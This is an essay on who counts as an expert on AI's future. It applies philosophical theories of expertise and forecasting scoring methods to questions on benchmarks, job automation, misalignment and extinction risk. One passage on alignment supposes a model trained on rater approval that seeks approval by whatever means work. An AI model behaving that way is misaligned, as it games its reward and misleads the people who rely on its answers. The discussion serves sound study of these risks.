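# What makes someone an expert on the future of AI

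## Four questions about the future of AI and the people who answer them

An expert, in the ordinary sense, is someone who knows or can do so much more than most people in some area that others have good reason to rely on them. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what makes someone an expert, and they mostly argue over settled cases such as doctors, weather forecasters, mathematicians and violinists. The future of artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case because no job, degree or license covers it, and most of the systems under discussion do not exist. Even so, many people speak about it publicly as experts, and governments act on what they hear.

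In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement, signed by many well-known people, warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed steps toward global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. He said the alarm bells were loudest from "the developers who designed it." In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that Guterres treated experts as united on a question that deeply divides them. Another objection is that the developers he cited were experts at designing AI systems, and that skill may or may not bring good judgment about the separate question of whether those systems will endanger humanity.

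Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing that control irreversibly and very soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 "international AI experts," who rated 24 risks over three rounds, and presents the results as a guide to which risks matter most. The panel rated how likely and how severe each harm was, which parts of the economy were most vulnerable, and who was responsible for addressing the risks. It isn't obvious that knowing how a neural network learns helps much in judging who is responsible.

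### The four questions

Here are four questions that people put to AI experts, in rough order of how hard it is to find out who was right.

1. Will AI pass a named benchmark by next year?
2. When will AI do every job better and more cheaply than people?
3. Would a system trained in a given way pursue goals its makers did not intend?
4. Will AI cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100?

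A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has a benchmark of software tasks. It estimates the longest task that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long human experts take. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted in the spring what task length the best model would reach by the end of the year. The benchmark left little room to dispute what would count as a correct answer, and the result would be known within months.

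Question 2 is about jobs, but only about what machines could do and at what price. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A country could therefore meet the condition while its laws kept every human judge and nurse in place. The answers also depend heavily on small changes in wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round, researchers gave a date decades later when asked about every occupation instead of every task. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours'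 *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may expect people to keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may just not have thought carefully.

The third question comes from the way developers make these systems. They adjust a very large set of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on a measure they choose, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever human raters approve of its answers. The result might be a system that tries to give good answers, or one that tries to get approval by whatever means work, and the two could score equally well during training. Researchers call the effort to get the intended result *alignment*. Question 3 is conditional, so it has an answer even if nobody ever trains the system it describes. A laboratory can train a small model and study how it behaves, but it can't do this with a system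 far more capable than any now running.

Question 4 combines two outcomes that people often confuse. AI Impacts asks about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely but expects machines to take control permanently should give a high probability. The date of 2100 makes the question somewhat more specific, but nearly everyone answering it now will have stopped working by then.

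Informed people disagree widely on the two big questions. On question 2, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that machines can outdo highly skilled professionals at non-physical work, provided that this happens at all this century. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written late in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that superintelligent systems will automate AI research, or even every digital task, within the following year. On question 4, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled Nordic researchers and experts, using an earlier deadline. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports the results. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance of catastrophe at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very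 weak. A third group held that people know far too little to make an estimate. If the third group is right, nobody has the expertise to judge the risk, including the mathematicians and those who think it is low.

### The five people

Now picture five people, any of whom a newspaper might introduce as an AI expert.

The engineer trains frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, at an AI company. She decides what goes into the training data, can tell early when a training run is going wrong, and has seen model test results that the public has not. The alignment researcher runs experiments to find out whether models still behave as intended when conditions change. The superforecaster earned that title by making highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved fairly soon. He has never trained a model. The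 growth economist studies why some economies grow faster than others and how long earlier inventions took to affect economic output. The official works for a government and has spent years among laboratory staff. She can follow and contribute to their arguments but could not do their work.

Researchers who collect forecasts already group people in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. 80,000 Hours considers similar groups and concludes that each has different weaknesses and none is expert on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) will arrive. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first, but they also have money to raise. Forecasters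 have good scores on near-term events, but their accuracy may not carry over to something radically new. Whether 80,000 Hours is right depends partly on what "expert" means, and judging its conclusion requires several distinctions.

### Skill, judgment and reputation

Philosophers separate *performative* experts, who are very good at doing things, from *cognitive* experts, who are very good at judging what is true. In *Experts*, Grundmann lists craftsmen, chess players and professional soccer strikers as performative experts. Scientists are the usual example of cognitive experts. All four test questions call for judgments, so they need cognitive experts.

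Much of the engineer's expertise is performative. Keeping a long training run going on thousands of chips is closer to building a house than to writing a forecast, and someone could do it superbly with no idea how the finished model will affect employment. But as Eder and Brössel acknowledge in their handbook entry *Experts*, the line between performing and judging is not strict. The engineer makes judgments all day, such as whether a new batch of data will help or whether a dip in performance is noise. Some of these are closely related to question 1, so it would be odd to ignore her on it, but they are not closely related to question 2. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about researchers in general, who can publish by specializing in one type of algorithm and still be poor at judging broad trends across the field.

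Being an expert is also different from being known as one. Grundmann argues that reputation is neither necessary for expertise, since some scientific geniuses go unrecognized, nor sufficient, since charlatans can have excellent reputations. Eder and Brössel add that if reputation made someone an expert, calling a popular quack a fake would be self-contradictory. A *reputational expert* is someone whom others regard, rightly or wrongly, as an expert. The term is not an insult, since most real experts are reputational experts too.

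A person's reputation in AI is often deserved but earned for something other than predicting its future. Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Fisher and Severini note that he was then the most cited researcher in computer science and later won a Nobel Prize. He earned that standing with discoveries that led to the AI boom of the 2010s, but readers of the statement could easily assume that it also makes him an expert on question 4. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton himself has attributed the split between AI's optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, adding that he is "mildly depressed." He may have been half joking, but if he meant it, his citation count doesn't indicate which camp is right.

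### Domain and time

Nobody is an expert on everything, so a person is an expert only relative to a *domain*, the philosophers' term for a set of questions or tasks. Whether someone is an expert also depends on the time. Grundmann's example is Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who placed the Earth at the center of the universe. Ptolemy was an expert in his own time, but he would not be one today, at least until he had caught up, because any high school student knows things about the solar system that he did not. Grundmann contrasts him with Franz Gall, who claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert, even in his own day, because the shape of the skull does not reveal personality and no amount of study could have made him good at reading it that way.

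People who talk about AI in 2100 might be like Ptolemy, who was wrong about a great deal in astronomy but still worth consulting because he was the best judge available at the time. Or they might be like Gall, whose phrenology gave him no expertise to consult. Learning, sincerity and a following don't settle which they are. Expertise on AI can also go out of date. Someone who knew language models thoroughly five years ago and then stopped reading could now know less about them than a recent graduate.

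Which experts a parliamentary committee should hear from depends on the domain it chooses. If the domain is machine learning, it should call the engineer and the alignment researcher but not the other three. If the domain is AI, which also includes how people use and regulate the technology, the official has relevant expertise, and so does the economist if she has studied automation. If it is the future of AI, the superforecaster can say that he is good at judging the future, and the economist can say that question 2 is about labor and prices. The engineer still has something to offer, but as one witness among several. The three phrases sound like names for roughly the same subject, so a committee could move from one to another without noticing.

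Survey organizers need a rule for who counts as an expert, and their rules differ. For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues for AI research, according to Portfolio. That rule admits a doctoral student with a single paper on a narrow algorithm. It may well miss the engineer, because the frontier companies publish less and less at those venues, and the survey team thinks company researchers are probably underrepresented. The Forecasting Research Institute draws its panel from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and it reports superforecasters as a separate group. So the economist is an expert in one survey and would not be invited to the other. Neither rule is a mistake, since some rule is necessary and publication is at least easy to check. Still, "AI experts think" refers to different people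 in the two surveys, and anyone reading a number for question 4 should check who supplied it.

Fisher and Severini would define the domain more broadly than either. They argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends mostly on beliefs about history and the long-run course of technology, and that training in computer science gives no special authority on these subjects. They allow that other disputes, such as whether current methods will plateau, are highly technical and that the public has good reason to defer to technical experts on them. Their argument weakens the engineer's claim to speak for everyone on question 2, but it does not show that historians would do better, because a domain can have no experts at all, however many people have studied it, as is the case with astrology.

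### No agreed definition

So far "expert" has meant something like "much better than most people at judging questions in a domain." That is too loose to settle hard cases, but Eder and Brössel report that no definition is widely accepted, and that the philosopher Oliver Scholz thinks it better to look for symptoms of expertise than to define it.

The proposals fall into families. On truth-linked accounts, which philosophers also call *veritistic*, experts have more true and fewer false beliefs in a domain than most people, and enough true ones in absolute terms. Knowledge-linked accounts require knowledge rather than just true belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. On understanding-linked accounts, an expert grasps why things in the domain are as they are. Grundmann himself prefers an evidence-linked account, on which an expert has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons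 better from it, and is good enough at this by an absolute standard. Skill accounts define expertise as an ability built up through practice and feedback. Functional accounts define experts by what they can do for others, such as helping laypeople or moving research forward. On reputational accounts, an expert is anyone who is regarded as one. Some sociologists tie expertise to immersion in a community of practitioners, and the official, who has never trained a model or published a forecast, has her best claim to expertise on this account.

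## Expertise as reliable true judgement

People consult experts to get true answers, so one obvious way to define an expert is by how many true answers she has. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known definition of this kind. According to Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, a cognitive expert in a domain meets three conditions:

1. Compared with the vast majority of people, she believes more truths about the domain "and/or" fewer falsehoods. Being highly confident of a truth counts as believing it.
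2. She has "a substantial body of truths in the target domain," however badly everyone else does.
3. She can use what she knows to reach true answers to new questions in the domain.

Goldman admits that the minimum in the second condition is very vague. When he restated the account in 2018, he replaced "and/or" with "and" and kept the minimum. His example was an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and has three true beliefs about it. She knows more about the planet than anyone else, but three true beliefs are too few to make her an expert. The engineer is in the same position if she knows three things about an unreleased model and nobody outside her company knows any.

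### From counting truths to competence

Requiring experts to have both more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs than most people causes a problem. If the engineer answers 1,000 questions about how to train language models and gets 900 right, she has 100 false beliefs. Her neighbor, who has never thought about the subject, has none. Most people are like her neighbor, so the engineer fails the second requirement. Grundmann raises this problem and finds that replacing "and" with "or" is no better, since a person who suspends judgment on nearly everything would then pass the comparison just by making few mistakes. Goldman's minimum would exclude that person, but then the minimum alone would determine who is an expert.

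Grundmann proposes looking at how someone forms beliefs instead of counting them. In his sense, a person is competent in a domain if she can reliably form many beliefs about it. Requiring many beliefs excludes someone who never commits himself, while requiring reliability excludes a gullible person, who may pick up more truths than a cautious one by believing everything he hears. The best definition Grundmann can find that ties expertise to truth is that an expert is more competent in the domain than most people at the time, and also competent enough in absolute terms.

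Other philosophers require experts to have knowledge, which a lucky guess can't provide. Eder and Brössel attribute to Elizabeth Fricker the view that an expert's beliefs would almost certainly be knowledge. Suppose someone says that AI will do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and chooses that year because her daughter turns 30 then. If she is right, her belief is true but isn't knowledge. A careful economist who settles on the same year after long study probably doesn't have knowledge either, because she could easily have settled on a different year. By Fricker's standard, there would be very few experts on question 2.

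### Children, copyists and Newton

Eder and Brössel point out that in a population with many children, any educated adult does better than most people in most domains. That doesn't make her an expert on chemistry. *What Do Experts Know* says that taking a chemistry course doesn't either, and considers raising the bar to the 99.99th percentile. In a world of about eight billion people, that would make roughly 800,000 people experts on chemistry. It would also produce as many experts on predicting personality from the stars and on what AI will do by 2100, because a ranking always puts someone at the top, even in a field where the best know nothing. Only an absolute minimum standard can exclude such a field.

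Defining experts by comparison with most people can also exclude people who deserve to be called experts. Eder and Brössel report the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson's objection that if all the laypeople in a domain died, most of the surviving experts would no longer be better than most people, so they would stop being experts even though they hadn't forgotten anything.

An absolute minimum has problems too. Watson argues that most of what Newton and Copernicus believed about astrophysics was false, so a strict enough minimum would exclude both as experts. He suggests letting the minimum vary with the period. Grundmann keeps the minimum fixed and lets only the comparison vary with time, which excludes Gall, the phrenologist. Grundmann wants Ptolemy to count as an expert, but it is less clear that he meets the fixed minimum. That depends largely on the domain. Ptolemy's models predicted the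 planets' positions fairly well, but he was wrong about what moves around what, so he could have been an expert on where Mars would be next month without being one on the layout of the solar system. Similarly, someone could be reliable about next year's benchmark scores but hopeless at predicting what happens once machines outdo people at everything.

Any definition of expertise based on true beliefs can wrongly include people who merely copy an expert. Goldman describes a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right about most things, his followers have about as many true beliefs as he does. Goldman's third condition seems to exclude them, because they can't answer a new question until the guru has spoken. But in Grundmann's example, the copyist can always get an answer. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician,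 immediately answers any question Max asks. Max can therefore form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, and because he learns them from a trustworthy source, they also count as knowledge. Grundmann thinks Max is obviously not an expert mathematician, so he rejects both the truth-linked and the knowledge-linked accounts.

Goldman could reply that experts must work out new answers themselves, though that reply is harder to defend because he lets them use "some external apparatus or data-banks," and a friend who always answers the phone is much like a data bank. Max is as good as Andrew for someone who only wants the right answer, as long as Andrew keeps taking his calls. But a committee that consults both men gets only one independent opinion. The same would be true if it consulted the engineer and an analyst who repeats whatever she tells him.

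The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs, and nobody could say he had copied them. Grundmann counts him as an expert who lacked understanding. Eder and Brössel doubt that he lacked it, because G. H. Hardy, his host at Cambridge, described what sounds like a real grasp of the mathematics. If expertise is tied to true judgement, he can count as an expert either way, and so can a superforecaster who is usually right but can't explain why. But nobody can check a hunch about 2100 by looking for a proof, as other mathematicians could with Ramanujan's results.

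### Knowing the arguments without knowing the answer

Goldman distinguishes the *primary* questions in a domain from the *secondary* ones. Primary questions are the ones researchers in the field want to answer. Secondary questions are about the evidence and arguments that bear on the primary questions, and how prominent researchers judge them. For example, whether a system trained in a given way would pursue unintended goals is a primary question, while what the published experiments found and how critics responded to them are secondary questions.

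An expert in what Goldman calls the strong sense knows an unusual amount about both the primary and the secondary questions. He also allows a weak sense, in which an expert knows a great deal about the secondary questions only. He imagines two people who disagree so strongly about the primary questions that one is largely right and the other largely wrong. The one who is largely wrong isn't an expert in the strong sense, but she may have read everything on the subject, and Goldman concedes that many people would still want to call her an expert. Grundmann thinks the weak sense is unnecessary, because she is an expert on a different domain, the literature.

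Suppose two alignment researchers have read the same papers on AI risk, and each can state the other's case fairly. One puts the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 at 70 percent, and the other at 1 percent. They can't both be close to the right answer. Both are experts in the weak sense. A listener can't tell from their knowledge of the literature which of them, if either, is an expert in the strong sense.

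In many fields, the distinction between knowing the literature and judging reliably hardly matters. A dentist who knows the literature on tooth decay will usually be right about tooth decay, because that literature contains many settled answers. The literature on question 4 consists mostly of unresolved arguments. A person could master all of it and be no more reliable on the primary question than before, though she'd be much better at explaining why people disagree. That can help the official, who may need to know which claims rest on experiments and which on analogy. The official should ask the researcher for that explanation, but shouldn't give the researcher's own probability the same authority.

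### Better than most and still usually wrong

On question 2, someone can be much more likely than the public to be right and still usually be wrong. Suppose an answer counts as correct if it is within five years of the true year, and that 2 percent of the public would answer correctly while the growth economist has a 10 percent chance. She would be five times as likely to be right as a member of the public, but she would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

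Those numbers are invented, but something similar has happened in political forecasting. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarizes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts who typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years' experience. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. Their knowledge of the subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Mizrahi's *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019) makes the much broader claim that an expert's judgment doesn't make a proposition significantly more likely to be true. This is hard to accept about a dentist looking at a tooth but easier to accept about long-range political forecasts, and forecasts of when machines will do every job look more like those.

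The right minimum depends on what the expert is for. Grundmann wants one because he thinks laypeople should defer to experts, and deferring to somebody who is wrong more often than right makes little sense. The economist falls far short of that standard. But a pension fund weighing early dates against late ones might reasonably pay for her opinion, since it can use a slightly better guess without deferring to anyone.

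### The argument that there are no experts on AI futures

A short argument leads from Goldman's minimum to the conclusion that nobody is an expert on the future of AI:

1. To be an expert in a domain, a person must reach a minimum level of true belief in it, however little other people know.
2. The domain of AI futures consists of questions such as when AI will do every job and whether it will cause human extinction.
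3. Nobody's beliefs about those questions reach the minimum.
4. Therefore nobody is an expert on AI futures.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. According to Grundmann, the philosopher David Coady disputes that expertise requires a minimum level of reliability. But without a minimum, a phrenologist in a town of phrenologists would be an expert if he made slightly fewer mistakes than everyone else.

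The description of the domain is easier to object to. Next year's benchmark scores are also part of AI's future, and the engineer may well be reliable about those. If the domain also includes easy truths, such as that AI systems in 2030 will use electricity, then most adults know a good deal about it. Eder and Brössel object more generally that it is hard to measure how much of a domain someone has mastered. These are fair points, but a defender of the argument can drop the phrase "AI futures" and talk only about questions 2 and 4, which would make the conclusion narrower but nearly as uncomfortable.

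Disagreement among informed people gives some support to the claim that nobody reaches the minimum. When they give dates decades apart for the automation of every job, most of them must be wrong, but not necessarily all. Showing that all of them are wrong would require a reason to think their evidence has no bearing on the answer, which is the kind of objection that defeats Gall. Question 2 seems safe from that objection, because falling costs and the history of earlier machines surely have some bearing on when AI will do every job, even if they leave a wide range of dates open. It is much less clear that question 4 is safe from it.

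One reply is to let the minimum depend on the period, as Watson does for Newton. Newton would fail a test based on modern physics, and it would be just as unfair to judge today's AI researchers by what people will know in 2100. But a minimum that falls with the general level of knowledge can fall to nothing. In a period when everyone is ignorant, the least ignorant person passes, so Gall might have passed too. The reply therefore needs a fixed minimum as well, perhaps that experts in any period must do better than a crude rule such as giving every outcome the same probability. Newton easily meets that requirement, but people disagree about whether anybody meets it on question 4. Even if somebody does, a committee that learns she is the best judge available in 2026 still won't know how far to believe her.

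The other reply is that true belief is the wrong thing to measure. A careful forecaster has a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 100 percent, that AI will do every job by 2047, and one for each other possible date. Goldman's definition mentions degrees of belief, but it counts only high ones in true propositions. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance to each of 40 events, of which 20 happen, is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. An insurer could set prices by her numbers, though she has no high degree of belief about any of the events. So even if nobody has enough true beliefs about question 2, some people may have credences about it that deserve attention.

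This seems to me the better reply, but it replaces Goldman's definition, and expertise can't consist only of calibration.

### A definition for people who predict

The philosophers Helmer and Rescher proposed a definition based on probabilities more than 40 years before Goldman's paper. Their *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959) argued that prediction and explanation have different logical structures in some sciences, and that expert judgment can be a method in its own right there. The RAND Corporation's 1960 edition counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences among these sciences. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article about Helmer's work, attributes to him the view that a prediction doesn't need a strict logical derivation and can draw on local, tacit and personal knowledge. If so, something other than a derivation has to distinguish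 an expert from a person with hunches.

For Helmer and Rescher, a predictive expert does well on two measures over the long run. Her *degree of reliability* is the share of cases in which she gave the highest probability to the outcome that happened. Her *degree of accuracy* is how closely her probabilities match the actual frequencies. If she is accurate, about 70 percent of the things she calls 70 percent likely should happen. Forecasters now call this calibration.

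To see why both are needed, suppose three people predict whether AI will pass each of 100 benchmarks within a year, and it passes 60.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Favored outcome happened | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% that AI passes, every time | 60 of 100 | Exact |
| Ben | 95% for the outcome he favors | 80 of 100 | 15 points too confident |
| Carla | 80% for the outcome she favors | 80 of 100 | Exact |

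Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which benchmarks AI will pass. She only needed to know the general rate at which AI passes them. Ben is much better at picking which ones it will pass, but anyone who bet at his odds would lose money. Only Carla does well on both measures. Ben and Carla's score of 80 should be compared with Ana's 60, which anyone who knew the general rate could have achieved.

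A table like this is possible for Question 1 because there are many benchmarks and a year is a short time. Question 4 will have only one outcome, so a person's reliability on it will be either 0 or 100 percent, and there will be no frequency to compare her probability with.

### Being reliable and being shown to be

Helmer and Rescher's measures are both scores on past predictions. If Carla had the same ability but had never made a forecast, she'd have no score, so she couldn't yet qualify as a predictive expert on their measures. She might already be one on Goldman's or Grundmann's account, because her tendency to get things right doesn't depend on anyone having tested it.

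A short record can also mislead. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 38 percent chance of getting at least six right, and a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time will often get no more than six. Brown (1970), in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, warned that in political, economic and military forecasting it may take many forecasts to tell accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

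The usual evidence supports the claim that nobody has been shown to reach the minimum on question 4, but not the stronger claim that nobody reaches it. One of the two alignment researchers who have read the same papers may have weighed the arguments correctly and arrived at a sensible probability. If so, she is reliable about something very important, but the committee has no track record it can use to distinguish her from her colleague.

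## Whether the reliability of AI forecasters can be checked

The committee could start a track record now by asking both alignment researchers for probabilities on a long list of smaller questions and scoring those probabilities once the outcomes are known. With either of the two scores that forecasting researchers mostly use, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability she really believes.

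### Scoring one forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Suppose the engineer gives an 80 percent chance that a model will pass a benchmark by next year. Her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. If 80 percent is what she believes, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 100 percent, her expected score worsens to 0.20.

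The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives a model a 0.8 probability of passing a test scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it passes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it fails. Scores closer to zero are better.

The two scores differ most on events that a forecaster has almost ruled out. Suppose one person gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Someone who had called the event impossible would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could make up for. If the event doesn't happen, the two people's scores differ by no more than about 0.01 under either rule, even though one gave a probability 10,000 times the other's.

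### The case against scoring extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no score can show who is good at estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They object mainly to using such estimates as a basis for government policy, which they think needs a justification that citizens can examine.

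Most estimates of risk start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the *reference class*. The insurer could choose drivers in the same city, drivers of the same age or owners of the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that this choice might change the estimate by 20 percent or so, which still leaves it good enough for selling insurance. The choice is more open to argument for political events. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at past cases of failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

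People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The classes also lead to different estimates, since many species have died out after a more capable one arrived but no machine has ever wiped out humanity. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI is more like a new species or another machine, which is much of what people were already arguing about.

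A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development.

The lack of a reference class also makes it hard to judge the forecaster. Suppose someone with an excellent record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would persuade few people, because elections are nothing like alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should treat a superforecaster's answer to question 4 the same way. They add that extinction is a rare kind of event, so a forecaster could overestimate such risks for her whole career without hurting her scores. Forecasts for 2100 also can't be fully scored for decades, and nobody could score them if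 humanity went extinct.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' estimates tend to be too high. One good reason they give is that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They also argue that an unsure forecaster loses far more on the logarithmic score by going too low than by going too high. This argument is weaker, because she still gets the best expected score by reporting the probability her beliefs imply. If she is torn equally between 1 percent and one in a million, that probability is the average, about 0.5 percent.

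### Telling F from G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show how hard it is to use scores to judge forecasts of rare events. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is obviously better. But they say that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of a better average logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the same chance of a better average Brier score.

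Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasoning in a footnote. G's floor, ε, is 0.01. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is roughly ε² and ε³. The scores also vary by chance. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so the difference between two averages of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). That has to be much smaller than F's advantage, so N must be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a hundred million and a trillion events.

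These figures are orders of magnitude, and they assume that F and G forecast *different* events. The last three rows below come from redoing the calculation with the constants left in, and are not Narayanan and Kapoor's figures.

| Questions each forecaster answers | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
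| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

For the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. One score has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two scores on separate questions has a variance of 0.5. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead once the advantage reaches 1.645 standard deviations. That takes 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025² questions, or about 2.2 billion for each forecaster, so Narayanan and Kapoor were too optimistic under their own set-up.

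The test needs far fewer questions if F and G answer the same ones. They give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1 percent, so luck affects both equally on those questions. The variance of the difference between their scores drops from 0.5 to about 0.000025, and 110,000 questions are enough. But 99 percent of those questions don't help distinguish F from G, because the two agree on them. If the test uses only events with probabilities below 1 percent, it needs about 1,100 questions.

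The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that average scores follow a normal curve. The normal curve is a rough fit in the last row, because only five or six of the 1,100 events are expected to happen. But G's forecasts imply eleven, so even a simple count of events would usually suggest that they are too high.

Exaggeration gets harder to detect as the probabilities shrink. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her estimates are probably too high, because if they were right, there was only a 5 percent chance that none of the events would happen. If she gives each event a 1 in 100,000 chance, the same test takes about 300,000 events.

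The bigger obstacle is finding suitable questions. Nobody can write 1,000 independent questions about human extinction, or about losing control of systems far more capable than today's, and have the answers by 2030. Banking or aviation might provide 1,000 questions about unlikely events that would resolve within a year, but a forecaster who did well on bank failures would still have to show that her skill carried over to AI.

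Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that people make claims about the risk anyway, and that calling it "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vague one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, yet they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which requires comparing two of them. Numbers also help people find a related prediction they can check. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 10 percent, and both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national power grid. If one gives that attack a 1 percent chance and the other 80 percent, their disagreement about it might be settled long before 2100. The defenders add that someone whom AI progress keeps surprising deserves less trust when she dismisses the long-run danger as hype.

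That is a good reason to write numbers down, but it doesn't supply the missing reference class. The point about trust also assumes that short-run accuracy is evidence of long-run accuracy, which can be partly tested.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Testing the reliability of AI forecasters requires careful answers to questions that no participant expects to see resolved, and people have little reason to work hard on those. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters to predict each other's answers. The organizers recruit people with strong records, split them into two independent groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast closely. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully and get near the truth, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

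Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might all give a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. The lazy answer is 0, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modeling gives 500 million. They could all win by saying 0. But if Anna always does the work, the other two know that somebody will, and everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer, then they can all settle only on 500 million. The last assumption fails for question 4, where the two alignment researchers both did the work and arrived at 70 percent and 1 percent.

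Reciprocal scoring has done well on questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to be scored against outcomes, against the forecasts of superforecasters, or not at all. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. In another study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the resulting ranking held up fairly well in hindsight. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 similar methods and calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising. He also notes that participants in the randomized experiment predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whereas the basic idea is for two similar groups to predict each other. He thinks the evidence for these methods as a whole is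 still too thin to recommend them for policy.

One advantage is that the organizers can pay at once. Lehmann notes that an expert on catastrophes can't look forward to a reward that arrives after the catastrophe. If the expert's pay depends on the outcome, she can collect it only if no catastrophe happens, so she might as well report no risk.

Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using private information, though, because a forecaster who has found something that the other group will miss scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that they all miss it. But no team, however large, would find the engineer's unpublished test results, so reciprocal scoring would reward her for ignoring them, even though they are the best reason to ask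 her.

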